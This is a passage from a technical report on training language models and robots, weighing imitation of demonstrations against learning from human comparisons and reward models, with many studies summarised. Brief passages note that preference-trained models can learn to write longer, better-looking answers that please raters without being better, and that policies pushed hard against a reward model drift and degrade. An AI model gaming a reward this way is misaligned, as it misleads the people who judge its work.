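In *InverseRLignment*, Sun and van der Schaar (2024) trained small models to imitate GPT-4's answers. The models matched or exceeded GPT-4's score on prompts that tested harmlessness, where only a few kinds of response are suitable, but fell short on requests for help, which allow many kinds of answer. The forward-KL explanation predicts this difference, although the two tasks also used different models.

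### Forgetting and generalization

A model may also lose less of what it already knew when it learns from its own outputs. Jiang and colleagues show that imitation can be written as reinforcement learning in which an output gets a reward of $1/\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ if it matches the demonstration exactly, and zero otherwise. The reward is larger for less likely demonstrations, so one with a probability of one in a million has a reward of a million. Imitation therefore pulls the model towards demonstrations even if it would almost never write them, while reinforcement learning on its own outputs can only strengthen those it already produces occasionally.

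The best-known evidence on generalization is *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, by Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025). In one task, a model learned to combine the numbers on four cards to make 24, with jacks, queens and kings all counting as 10. The test then counted them as 11, 12 and 13. Reinforcement learning raised success under the new rules from 11.5% to 15.0%, while further imitation lowered it to 3.4%. In a navigation task with changed directions, reinforcement learning raised success from 80.8% to 91.8%, while imitation lowered it to 1.3%. The reward came from an automatic checker rather than human preferences. The model also needed some imitation first to give answers in a usable format.

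*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) disputes the general conclusion. It attributes much of the failure to training with instructions that never vary, which lets a model ignore them. When the instructions varied and the demonstrations included the reasoning, imitation matched or beat reinforcement learning on the card game and on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle.

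*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that, at the same level of skill on a new task, models trained by reinforcement learning with automatic rewards kept more of their old abilities than models trained by imitation. The amount forgotten depended mainly on how far the model had moved from the original, measured by the KL divergence on the new task. In a small artificial task, the researchers built demonstrations that solved it with the least possible movement. Imitating those caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so the advantage isn't specific to reinforcement learning. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) similarly attributes the advantage to training on the model's own outputs, and suggests that outputs from a slightly older version of the model may be enough.

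We can't infer much about human raters from either result. In the card game, a checker can determine exactly which answers are right, but a policy trained hard against a reward model can move far from the original policy and get worse.

### Longer and better-looking answers

Part of the measured advantage of feedback may come from raters' tastes in style rather than from better answers. If raters like long, confident or neatly formatted answers, preference feedback will teach a model to write them, and raters with the same tastes will favor that model in the evaluation. Imitation doesn't get this boost, since demonstrators often write less than raters would like to read.

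In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Goyal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a rule that scored answers only on length. Training with this rule reproduced most of the improvement over the imitation-trained models. However, the judge was a language model, which may have favored length more than a careful person would. In the Reddit experiment, length explained only about a third of the feedback-trained model's advantage.

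### Gains from demonstrations alone

If these explanations are right, a developer should be able to improve on plain imitation without collecting any comparisons. Two kinds of method do.

In *self-play fine-tuning* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024), the model answers the prompts from its own demonstration set. The developer then trains it with a loss like DPO's, with each demonstration as the preferred answer and the model's own as the rejected one, and repeats the process with the new model. For a seven-billion-parameter model that had already imitated the same data, the method raised the average score on a set of standard tests from 58.1 to 63.2.

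The result is surprising, because in theory the method has nothing new to learn. Pan and colleagues prove that, if preferred and rejected answers are drawn independently, the policy that minimizes the DPO loss is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

where $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are the distributions of preferred and rejected answers. In self-play the rejected answers come from the reference model itself, so with $\beta = 1$ the right side reduces to $\pi_w$, the demonstrators' distribution. Perfect imitation would end in the same place. The gain must come from how training gets there, for instance by pushing down the model's own mistakes.

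With a smaller $\beta$, the policy overshoots the demonstrations. Suppose 60% of the demonstrations mention the poster's main worry, but only 30% of the model's summaries do. With $\beta = 1$ the share rises to 60%, and with $\beta = 0.5$ it rises to 84%. Overshooting helps when the demonstrators differ from the model by being better, but it also exaggerates differences that aren't improvements, such as using more exclamation marks.

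Inverse reinforcement learning has the same risk. In one version, a second network learns to tell demonstrations from the model's outputs, and the policy earns a reward for outputs that look like demonstrations. If the network does this perfectly, the reward is

$$r(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{demo}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}$$

which is zero everywhere once the two distributions match. Maximizing it on the policy's own samples minimizes the reverse KL divergence, so the method combines practice on the model's own text with concentration on what demonstrators would write.

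Sun and van der Schaar expected such a network to pick up on GPT-4's verbal habits instead of its quality. They therefore trained a reward model to prefer outputs of the imitation-trained model to outputs of the same model before imitation. This is close to D-REX, which ranked an imitator above noisier versions of itself. They then used the reward model for best-of-n:

| Opponent | Harmlessness: won / lost | Helpfulness: won / lost |
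|---|---|---|
| Imitation-trained model | 68% / 18% | 93% / 3% |
| Best-of-n with a preference-trained reward model | 42% / 23% | 32% / 38% |

A method that used no human comparisons clearly beat imitation and did about as well as a reward model trained on them. GPT-4 both wrote the demonstrations and judged the results, which probably favored a method built to reproduce its answers. The models were also small (GPT-2 and a Gemma model with two billion parameters), and there might be less room to improve on imitation with larger ones.

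### Rivals and partners of the argument

Length and style are the most direct alternatives to the common argument, because to the extent that they explain a gain, the model has come to suit the raters' taste without becoming better. Practice on the model's own text, concentration on likely outputs and reduced forgetting could also explain any particular gain. All three can improve a model even when the training signal comes only from a teacher's labels, an automatic checker or demonstrations.

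Negative signal and the knowledge mismatch depend on a judge who can recognize a wrong answer, but not necessarily one who can recognize anything better than the demonstrations. They are therefore reasons to doubt that feedback beats imitation only when raters can recognize better answers, but not to doubt that it does so when they can. Such raters can still add to all of these effects, which preference feedback usually combines. To measure each one's contribution, researchers have to hold the others fixed, as Swamy and colleagues tried to do when they tested whether judging is simpler for a model to learn.

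## Whether judging is simpler to learn than doing

Judging can also be easier than doing in that a model needs fewer examples to learn it. Suppose a model could learn what makes a summary good from a few thousand comparisons, but would need far more data to learn to write a good one. Training a reward model first might then help even if the raters write as well as they judge.

The main evidence comes from *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025), which calls this difference a generation–verification gap. Motwani and colleagues used the same term for an advantage in accuracy, not in the amount of data needed for learning.

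### Why a reward model shouldn't help

A developer can use comparisons to train the policy directly, as in DPO, or to first train a reward model that scores fresh samples. In theory, the extra step can lose information but can't add any, because the reward model only predicts what a rater would think of a new summary, and no rater has given a new opinion. By the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, processing data can't add information about where the data came from.

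Swamy and colleagues prove that in an idealized case both routes lead to the same policy. Every policy implies a score for each summary, namely the logarithm of the probability that it writes that summary. Assume that the reward model can represent exactly these scores and no others, that training finds the exact optimum, and that a bonus for varied outputs replaces the reference policy. Fitting a reward model to the comparisons is then the same problem as fitting a policy to them, so both produce the same scores. The best policy for a score $r$ writes each summary with a probability proportional to $e^r$, which leads straight back to the directly trained policy:

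$$r(x,y)=\log \pi(y\mid x)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\; e^{r(x,y)}=\pi(y\mid x)$$

For example, if raters prefer summary A to summary B 75% of the time, the reward model scores A 1.1 higher, and reinforcement learning then makes A three times as likely as B. Training directly on the comparisons produces the same ratio in one stage. This equivalence also holds with a reference policy, provided the network can represent the best possible policy. Swamy and colleagues similarly prove that, for demonstrations, a simplified version of self-play fine-tuning makes the same average updates as plain imitation.

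In practice the two routes don't perform equally well. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models, a family of small open language models, on the Reddit summarization data. The reward model and the directly trained policy started from the same imitation-trained model and learned from the same comparisons. In the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new training pair. Both versions used the DPO loss and the same number of updates, so they differed only in their training pairs.

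The online version's win rate, with GPT-4o as the judge, was 10 to 12 percentage points higher. The gap stayed about the same when the researchers used only a fraction of the comparisons, and a second pass of direct training didn't remove it. But the directly trained policy improved further when they continued training it using a reward model trained on the same comparisons as the policy.

### Five explanations that fell short

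Swamy and colleagues considered five other explanations before proposing their own.

Fresh samples may be valuable in themselves, because they show what the policy currently does. Swamy and colleagues object that the labels on these samples come from a reward model trained only on the old comparisons. With unlimited computing power, a developer could work out the best policy for that reward model without drawing a sample. The objection is weaker than it sounds, because training on a model's own text can help with ordinary amounts of computing power even if it adds no information, as the distillation experiments in the previous section showed.

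Another possible explanation is that direct training doesn't keep the policy close to the reference policy on outputs the comparisons don't cover. But in earlier work, adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO closed only part of the gap, and some methods that use no reference policy do well. In the new experiments, both versions also had the same form of penalty.

Online training might be an easier optimization problem. Both versions used the same optimizer, so that can't be the reason, but redundant samples could still make the computation easier, much as extra numbers make a Sudoku easier even when it already has only one solution. To test this, the researchers added enough posts to nearly triple the online training set, and the win rate barely changed.

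Reward models might also make better use of varied data, such as comparisons of summaries from many policies. To test this, the researchers built a narrow dataset in which every summary came from the imitation-trained model and GPT-4o chose the winners. Online training still improved the directly trained policy.

The last of the five explanations is that reward models generalize better to unfamiliar outputs. They did pick better summaries from new samples than a DPO policy's implied scores did. But they also better predicted held-out comparisons of the familiar kind, so this can't be the whole reason, and something else must make reward models easier to learn.

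These experiments show only that none of the five factors alone accounts for the gap. The factors may still contribute to it, as Swamy and colleagues acknowledge.

### Learning a simple rule first

One explanation is that a good reward function is often simpler than the policy that maximizes it. Judging a route through a maze, for example, only requires checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while producing one requires knowing which way to turn at every junction. Neural networks tend to find simple rules that fit their training data, even when they are large enough to represent complicated ones, so a reward model can learn the simple rule from relatively few comparisons. Reinforcement learning then looks for a policy that does well by that rule.

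Many policies fit a limited set of comparisons, some for odd reasons. Direct training can end at any of these, whereas the two steps together narrow the search to policies that are optimal for a simple reward. Swamy and colleagues prove that direct training with the same restriction would give the same result, again assuming that the networks can represent the solutions. But they know of no convenient way to impose the restriction without learning the reward first.

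This seems to conflict with the earlier theorem, in which every policy corresponds to a reward and the other way around. The two can correspond exactly and still differ in complexity, because a policy has to choose a summary's first word before the rest exists. With $\beta = 1$ and every option equally likely at first, the value of a possible next word $a$ after the text $s$ is

$$Q(s,a)=\log\sum_{y\,\text{ beginning with }\,s,a} e^{r(x,y)}$$

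where the sum covers all the ways to finish the summary. Suppose a summary can begin in two ways, each with three possible endings. The finished summaries score 0, 0 and 2 after the first beginning, and 1, 1 and 1 after the other. The sums are 9.4 and 8.2, so the best policy chooses the first beginning 54% of the time, even though its endings have a lower average score. A reward model never needs to work this out. A policy trained directly on comparisons has to learn it for every word.

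Some evidence suggests that judging summaries is simple in this sense. In best-of-n, reward models much smaller than the policy chose summaries about as good as those chosen by much larger reward models.

Swamy and colleagues also predicted that the gap would disappear on tasks where judging is as complicated as doing. In one test, the models wrote two-word summaries, which require almost no planning. Online training improved the directly trained policy by about one point at most. The other test replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a reference summary. A judge would need to know the reference summary for each post, and anyone who knew it could copy it out. Online training gave no improvement, although another pass of direct training raised the score slightly, so the policy still had room to improve.

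Both tests used fresh samples and gained almost nothing, which counts against the idea that fresh samples are enough. But they don't isolate simplicity as the cause. Practice on the model's own text should also matter less in a two-word output than in a fifty-token one, because early mistakes have no room to cause later ones. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model wasn't given the reference summary, so it would have had to infer the reference for any post it hadn't memorized. That test should fail under any theory in which the gain depends on an accurate reward model.

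The one-point figure also isn't directly comparable to the gap of 10 to 12 points, because the short-summary test continued from the directly trained policy, while the larger gap came from online training that started from the imitation-trained model. The explanation also predicts that the gap will vanish with enough comparisons. The gap didn't shrink with the amounts available, which Swamy and colleagues take to mean that the dataset was still too small. They may be right, but this interpretation makes the explanation harder to refute.

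### A judge that cannot perform

*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin et al., 2025) challenges one part of this account. It compares an ordinary, or explicit, reward model with the *implicit* reward model inside a DPO policy, which scores an output by the log of the ratio between its probability under the policy and its probability under the reference model. The two can share the same network, data and loss, yet the implicit one usually ranks outputs less accurately. A natural explanation is that its network has to learn to write good outputs as well as recognize them.

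Razin and colleagues prove that it doesn't. An implicit reward model can score every correct answer at least $\delta$ above every incorrect one while its policy satisfies

$$\pi(\text{correct}\mid x)\;\le\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{correct}\mid x)\; e^{\delta/\beta}$$

With $\delta = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the right side is about 22,000 times the original probability. If the reference model gives a correct answer once in $10^{15}$ attempts, a perfect judge built on it might still give one only once in 45 billion attempts. Reinforcement learning with the same $\beta$ and a reward of 1 for correct answers would do no better than DPO, by the exact solution given early in this report.

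The researchers tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network of points that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but no known method finds a valid one quickly in every network. They trained a billion-parameter model to prefer valid routes to invalid ones. On new networks, the implicit reward model was right 99.3% of the time and the explicit one 98.0%. The policy behind the implicit reward model didn't produce a single valid route, even for the networks in its training data.

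Razin and colleagues found a different reason why implicit reward models usually do worse. These models rely heavily on exact wording, because raising the probability of one word lowers the probability of alternatives, including synonyms. In one experiment, models learned to prefer a few sentences expressing agreement to a few expressing disagreement. Both kinds of reward model ranked those sentences perfectly. When the researchers paraphrased the sentences, the explicit reward models were still right every time, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time, far below chance.

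The effect was smaller with realistic data. The table shows average accuracy for six language models that learned from a general set of chat comparisons.

| Test pairs | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training data | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

The implicit models did better on mathematics and code, which is hard to explain if their problem was simply that they had something more complicated to learn.

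These results weaken one piece of Swamy and colleagues' evidence. They had attributed the lower ranking accuracy of policy-based scores to the need to learn something more complex, but Razin and colleagues show that such a model can rank very well without learning to generate. The claim about the final policies still stands, because a policy can rank given pairs correctly and still write badly. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that a generation–verification gap may help explain why policies trained with DPO do worse than policies trained through a reward model. However, they suggest reliance on surface words as another possible cause, and the summarization experiments don't separate the two. The Hamiltonian cycle experiment is also a clear case of judging being simpler to learn than doing, since the network learned to judge cycles but not to produce them.

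### Later theory and tests

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest theoretical support for the idea of a simple reward. It considers outputs of two tokens and a reward that depends on only $k$ of $d$ features of the first token. A reward model can exploit this, and its error with $n$ comparisons shrinks roughly as $k\log d/n$. In direct training, the value of the first token also depends on what the reference model is likely to write next, so all $d$ features can matter and the error shrinks only as $d/n$. With 10 relevant features out of 1,000, $k\log d$ is about 69, while $d$ is 1,000.

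The example is narrow because the proof that direct training cannot do better applies only above roughly $d^2$ comparisons, which would be a million here, and the faster rate requires a method that searches for the few relevant features. Razin and colleagues object that this method fits one particular reward and that the reward models aren't of the usual kind. But Shi and colleagues found that ordinary reward models also learned more from scarce data than DPO did, in small experiments with a GPT-2 model and 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons.

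They also show that training a reward model first can work less well than training the policy directly if the policy can represent the best solution but the reward model can't represent the true reward. If both are equally limited, the two methods perform the same, as in Swamy and colleagues' idealized case. So a simple true reward helps only if the reward model can learn it.

That can fail in practice. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) reports an attempt to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model to judge its own responses. The training had limited success, and the trained judge improved the policy no more than prompting the same model to judge did. The paper concludes that the judge needs to be more capable than the policy. That conclusion is about how accurate one model is relative to another, and a task can still be simpler to judge than to perform even if a small model judges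 it badly.

*Aletheia* (2026) studies models that only judge code. Online training beat offline training in best-of-n selection by 23.3 points for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and by 6.7 points for one with 14 billion. The online method could check the model's new verdicts against known answers, which gave it information that the fixed dataset lacked. The comparison is therefore a poor test of Swamy and colleagues' explanation, but it shows that online training can have a large advantage without a learned reward model.

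### From comparisons to demonstrations

Even if Swamy and colleagues are right, their experiments compare two ways of using the same comparisons. Every policy had already been trained on the same demonstrations, and nobody tested whether more demonstrations would have helped as much. The result supports training a reward model once a developer has comparisons. The case for collecting comparisons in the first place would need evidence that models can learn the simple rule from them with fewer labels, or less of people's time, than from demonstrations.

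Judging isn't obviously simpler to learn than doing, because demonstrations also contain information about what counts as good. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that sees only correct answers and knows that the rule for correctness is one of a limited number of candidates. Imitation can fail badly in this setting. For example, one candidate rule might accept only the answer 0, while another accepts both 0 and 1. If every demonstrated answer is 0, the demonstrations fit both rules. A policy that answers 1 to every new question still fits the demonstrations perfectly if the second rule is true, so the imitation loss doesn't penalize it.

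A single comparison that ranked 0 above 1 would rule out the second rule. But a better learner doesn't need that comparison, because it can answer 0, which both rules accept. Joshi and colleagues turn this idea into a general method. The method gives each candidate rule a weight, adds up the weights of the rules that accept each answer, and chooses the answer with the highest total. After each demonstration, it discards the rules that reject the demonstrated answer and doubles the weight of the remaining rules that reject the answer it chose. If the demonstrations are always correct, the method makes at most $\log_2|\mathcal{R}|$ mistakes, where $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate rules. For a million rules, that is at most 19 mistakes.

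A developer couldn't run this method on a neural network, because the network can represent far too many rules to weigh one by one. The method also guarantees only performance close to the demonstrator's. Still, it shows that a simple reward is not by itself a reason to use comparisons, because a learner can exploit that simplicity with demonstrations alone if it looks for the rule behind them instead of copying them. Sun and van der Schaar's experiment also suggests this, since their reward model built from demonstrations did about as well as one trained on preferences.

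*Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the missing step because it compares different kinds of data. One learner receives $n$ correct solutions from an expert. The other receives $n$ of the model's own attempts, with labels showing whether and when each one reaches the right answer. Each solution has a budget of $H$ tokens and scores one point for every token left when it reaches the answer, so faster solutions score more.

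In the worst case, any learner that only imitates falls short of the expert by about $H/\sqrt{n}$ points, where $H$ is the token budget and $n$ is the number of examples. A learner that trains a judge on the labels, then optimizes the policy against that judge, falls short by only about $H/n$. With a budget of 1,000 tokens and 10,000 examples, the shortfalls are 10 points and 0.1 points, ignoring constants. To halve the shortfall, the imitator needs four times as much data and the other learner needs twice as much.

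The proof needs two conditions. First, the expert's solutions must vary in how quickly they reach the answer, which makes it hard for an imitator to learn which habits matter. If every demonstration were as quick as possible, the lower bound for imitation would disappear, so the result is compatible with that of Joshi and colleagues, whose fastest rate assumes perfect demonstrations. Second, the original model must sometimes produce solutions clearly better than its own average for the judge to select. In tests with a Llama model on competition mathematics, about a quarter of the correct solutions were good enough.

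Setlur and colleagues state that they don't assume verifying is easier to learn than generating. Simplicity still matters because the guarantee for the judge gets weaker as the number of possible scoring rules grows. But the advantage comes mainly from the labels, because a learner can use them to distinguish the better solutions among many varied ones, whereas with demonstrations it has to copy them all. The labels are also more informative than comparisons because they identify which solutions are correct. Extending the result to human raters would require a further proof that allows for relative and sometimes mistaken judgments.

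On the mathematics problems, best-of-n with a learned judge needed about an eighth of the computation, or a sixth of the training data, to match imitation. But the imitation baseline was rather weak. Its demonstrations consisted of a random number of wrong solutions followed by a right one, so the model learned to write wrong solutions before right ones.

*Learn from What We HAVE* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) found a similar advantage with simulated robots that had to open objects such as doors, where nothing visible shows which way the object moves. A policy that took its earlier attempts into account failed on 20% of the objects. The failure rate was 2% when a simpler policy proposed actions and a separate judge used the earlier attempts to choose among them. Judging is plausibly simple here, because after a failed pull the judge only has to detect that a proposal is another pull. The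 labels came from a simulator that had access to the right action, so the experiment shows little about human raters.

Setlur and colleagues sorted the mathematics problems by how much their solutions' scores varied. The advantage reversed in the group with the least variation, where imitation beat best-of-n. Imitation is easy when a problem has essentially one good solution, but a learned judge still makes mistakes. The researchers found the same reversal in an artificial task where they could control the variation directly.

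## Tasks where imitation beats comparisons

Imitation beat a learned judge on the mathematics problems that had essentially one good solution. It has advantages on other tasks too, because a single comparison carries very little information, raters can compare only what the policy already produces, and people can perform some skills more easily than they can assess them from a recording.

### What comparisons can't supply

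Suppose either of two outputs is equally likely to be the better one. A comparison by a rater who is right with probability $p$ then carries

$$I = 1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information about which is better. That is one bit for a rater who never errs, 0.16 bits for one who is right 73% of the time, and 0.007 bits at 55%. A demonstration specifies a whole output. If the model gives each of the 48 tokens in a summary a probability of 0.5, the summary carries 48 bits, as much as about 300 comparisons by the 73% rater.

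This count exaggerates the advantage of demonstrations, because many of the 48 bits only record which of several equally good wordings the demonstrator chose. That may be why comparisons helped more than further demonstrations in the book experiment. Information per label matters more when the goal is to copy one person's particular way of doing something. Picking out one of a million equally plausible writing styles takes about 20 bits, which a few of the person's emails might provide. Getting those bits from comparisons would take 20 flawless ones, or about 126 at 73% accuracy, and only if every pair split the remaining styles in half.

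A reward model trained on few comparisons can also be misleading. *Joint Demonstration and Preference Learning Improves Policy Alignment with Human Feedback* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two equally good actions. An imitator takes both about equally often, as the demonstrators do, but one noisy comparison can teach the reward model that the first is better. The paper's method trains the reward model on demonstrations and comparisons together. The paper reports that this method beats standard RLHF and DPO by large margins, especially when good comparisons are scarce.

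Comparisons also do little for a policy that almost never produces a good output. If one in a million of its outputs is good, a developer who collects 500 comparisons shows raters 1,000 outputs, with a 0.1% chance that any of them is good. A single demonstration gives the model a good output to learn from.

This exploration limit is less severe if raters can recognize partial progress. Suppose a task has three steps and the policy gets each one right 1% of the time, so it completes the task about once in a million attempts. A rater who cares only about completion will almost never have a reason to prefer one attempt over another. But about one attempt in a hundred gets past the first step, and a rater who notices can reward it. Once the policy does the first step reliably, it needs about another hundred attempts to get the second step right once. In Enduro, raters helped by rewarding this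 kind of progress.

Finally, some skills are hard to describe or see. Someone folding a shirt feels how hard to pull the cloth, but a video doesn't show the force. A device that records her movements may still capture the skill. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) note in *π0.7*, a paper on a robot model from the company Physical Intelligence, that it is hard to put into words what a cleanly folded T-shirt looks like. But most people who can't describe a neat fold can still recognize one. So tacit skill is a good reason to prefer demonstrations to written instructions, but it favors them over comparisons only when the recordings people compare don't show what matters.

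### A contest in Minecraft

Minecraft is a video game in which players explore and build in a world made of blocks. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) describes BASALT, a 2022 competition in which 63 teams built agents for four tasks in the game. The agents had to find a cave, make a beautiful waterfall and photograph it, pen in two animals of the same kind in a village, and build a house in the village's style. The game gave no score for these tasks. Human judges watched videos of two agents attempting the same task and picked the better one, and a rating system turned their choices into scores.

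The organizers wanted to promote fine-tuning from human feedback, but they let teams use any method. They supplied demonstrations and VPT, an OpenAI model that had learned to play from videos.

| Entry | Main method | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Two expert players | | 2.43 and 2.17 |
| GoUp (1st) | Scripts, image detectors and imitation | 0.73 |
| UniTeam (2nd) | Copying actions from similar moments in the demonstrations | 0.13 |
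| voggite (3rd) | Imitation with some hand-written rules | 0.06 |
| Organizers' baseline | Plain imitation | −0.32 |
| KAIROS | Imitation and comparisons | −0.36 |
| KABasalt | Imitation and comparisons | −0.38 |
| Random actions | | −1.35 |

GoUp used imitation to make its agent explore. The team trained detectors on about 26,000 hand-labeled images so that the agent could recognize caves, animals and building sites. They scripted the construction of the house. UniTeam's agent searched the demonstrations for the moment most like its current situation, then copied the player's actions until the two situations differed too much. Voggite gave extra weight to rare but important actions, such as pouring water from the bucket.

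KAIROS trained its agent to imitate the demonstrations and also to score well on a reward model trained on comparisons of the agent's own attempts. KABasalt likewise planned to follow imitation with a reward model trained on preferences. Both finished slightly below the plain imitation baseline overall but did slightly better than it at building houses.

This is weak evidence against comparisons. GoUp's lead probably comes largely from its scripts and labeled images, so the baseline is a better reference point for the two preference-based entries. They trail it by only 0.04 and 0.06, while the baseline trails the weaker human player by about 2.5.

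The rules also favored demonstrations. When the organizers retrained the finalists' agents, they allowed at most ten hours of human feedback across all four tasks, and up to four days of training on a single graphics card. Teams could use far more hours of demonstrations. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023) count 361 hours in *BEDD*, a later paper on the competition's data. KABasalt also had to make VPT work with existing reinforcement learning software, and was still adding features after the competition.

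KAIROS had won the 2021 competition with a different approach, according to *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022). The team's agent combined scripts, imitation for navigation, and an image classifier trained on about 82,000 labeled images. The runner-up used only imitation.

The third-placed team, NotYourRL, did train a reward model on comparisons, but ran out of time to collect human ones, so a program labeled the clips instead. It ranked human play above the agent's, the agent's play above random play, and later clips above earlier ones. The reward model predicted these labels with over 80% accuracy on all four tasks, but training on it didn't visibly improve the agent, so the team submitted only the part trained by imitation. The labels probably contained too little about what makes a good waterfall or animal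 pen, so the reward model could predict them well without learning the task.

### Robots and web browsers

Demonstrations are still a main source of skill in robotics. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a robot model that first imitated over 100,000 hours of recordings of people handling objects with handheld grippers, then about 10,000 hours of recordings made mostly with robots. Its developers used no preference feedback in either stage. After further training on an average of less than ten hours of data per task, the model succeeded in 75% of attempts at four difficult tasks, compared with 40% for Physical Intelligence's older π0.5.

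Feedback becomes more useful once a robot can roughly do the job. In *π\*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) began with tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. They then let the robots practice while people labeled each attempt a success or a failure and sometimes took over the controls to correct a mistake. A second network learned to predict how much longer the robot needed to finish, and the researchers used its predictions to mark each action as better or worse than expected. They trained the policy to imitate all the actions with these marks attached, then prompted it to produce only the better kind. Compared with the same model before practice, this more than doubled the number of successes per hour at folding varied laundry and making espresso, and roughly halved the failure rate.

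For T-shirts and shorts, Amin and colleagues used no corrections. Two rounds of 300 attempts each raised the number of successes per hour by 50%. The success labels from those 600 attempts carried at most 600 bits, although the recordings also showed which attempts were fast. This small amount of feedback helped so much because the policy already succeeded often. Amin and colleagues think corrections alone wouldn't fix everything, since taking over disrupts the robot's work and even experts can't easily use corrections to improve its overall speed.

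A few months later, Ai and colleagues used human judgments to label recordings for imitation. They trained π0.7 on good and bad recordings together, including failures and attempts by robots trained with reinforcement learning. People scored the recordings' quality from 1 to 5 and marked mistakes, and the model received these labels in its prompt. A user can then ask for top quality, high speed and no mistakes. On tasks such as making espresso, the model matched specialists tuned by reinforcement learning, without extra training for each task. The training is imitation, but it relies on people's judgments and on behavior that earlier robots found through practice.

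Robotics studies that compare reinforcement learning with imitation mostly use success signals rather than human preferences, and they often favor reinforcement learning. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites an experiment in which reinforcement learning succeeded about 94% of the time in familiar settings and 75% in unfamiliar ones, compared with 78% and 55% for imitation. A replication produced a better imitation-trained model, but it was still clearly worse than the reinforcement learning model. *A Survey on Efficient Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) reports a policy that improved from 4% to 97% with a single demonstration.

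In a small test on a real robot in *RLinf-VLA* (2025), the two policies each closed a drawer in eight of ten attempts. But the imitation policy copied inefficient habits of the human operators, such as rotating before pushing, while the other policy pushed the drawer directly.

Some robotics researchers train on preferences after imitation. Amin and colleagues cite work that applied DPO to people's preferences between a robot's attempts to pick up and place objects. *JevVLA* (2026) mentions methods that train a policy to favor corrected actions over unsuccessful ones, which makes each correction both a demonstration and a comparison.

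Agents that use a web browser may learn more from a person's decisions than from their clicks. *Scalable Behaviour Cloning on Browser Using via Skill Distillation* (2026) argues that these agents can already click and type, but often don't know which page to open or when to stop. People show this knowledge in the paths they take, though they rarely write it down. Copying their clicks fails when a page's layout changes, so the paper proposes turning recordings into written instructions that explain when to use a procedure, how to tell that it has worked and how to recover from a failure. This is a good reason to record people at work, but it isn't an argument against comparisons, because someone who couldn't find the right page on an airline's website could still tell whether the agent had booked the right flight.

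### When a teacher can do what the student can't

*SynthDemo-RL* (Kingetsu, Kurihara et al., 2026) measured the exploration limit directly. It tested a robot model that had imitated human demonstrations in a simulator on 57 altered tasks, for example with objects in different places. The model failed all 50 attempts on 27 of these tasks. Reinforcement learning with an automatic success checker led to at least one success on 10 of the 27, but none on the other 17.

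The researchers then built a teacher, a program that knew the exact position of every object. After failed attempts, the language model GPT-5.5 revised the teacher's plan. The teacher was too slow to control a robot in normal use, but it eventually produced 50 successful demonstrations of each task. The student imitated these and then went through the same amount of reinforcement learning as before. It now had some success on all 27 tasks and averaged over 97% success on both kinds of altered task.

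The checker was probably at least as accurate as a human rater, so poor judging can't explain why reinforcement learning alone failed. A human rater might even have helped by preferring a near miss to a complete failure, whereas the checker scored both zero.

The same simulator shows how much the quality of the demonstrations matters. On the original tasks, the researchers trained one student on the program's demonstrations and another on the same number of human ones:

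| Demonstrations | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| From the program | 56.7% | 96.0% |
| From people | 97.7% | 97.4% |

Imitating human demonstrations worked so well that reinforcement learning added almost nothing, but it added nearly 40 points after imitation of the program's demonstrations. The trained model was then more reliable than the program, which had succeeded on 73.6% of its first attempts.

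Small language models face the same limit. A model that never solves a hard mathematics problem earns no reward from an answer checker, but it can still imitate a larger model's solution. Training a student model to imitate a teacher in this way, called *distillation*, can then beat reinforcement learning. Even when the student solves many problems, reinforcement learning may have only a small advantage. In experiments by Yuan and colleagues, imitating only the teacher's correct solutions worked almost as well, and the student did not have to repeat the search that the teacher had already done through reinforcement learning.

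### Writing like a particular person

A handful of examples can be enough to teach a model someone's style. Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, asked 16 people for four emails each, written from scratch or edited from a GPT-4 draft. The researchers trained a separate copy of Mistral 7B, a small open model, on each person's emails. The participants then compared new emails from several systems without knowing which system had written them.

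| System | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 with only the task | 27.3% |
| GPT-4 with the participant's own instructions | 46.9% |
| GPT-4 with the four emails in its prompt | 51.6% |
| Mistral, plain imitation | 55.5% |
| Mistral, DITTO | 68.8% |

DITTO, the researchers' own method, resembles self-play fine-tuning. It treats the person's emails as better than all of the model's, and it also treats emails from later versions of the model as better than those from earlier versions. (It can also damage other abilities, and some of the models answered requests for code by saying they had no idea how to write it.)

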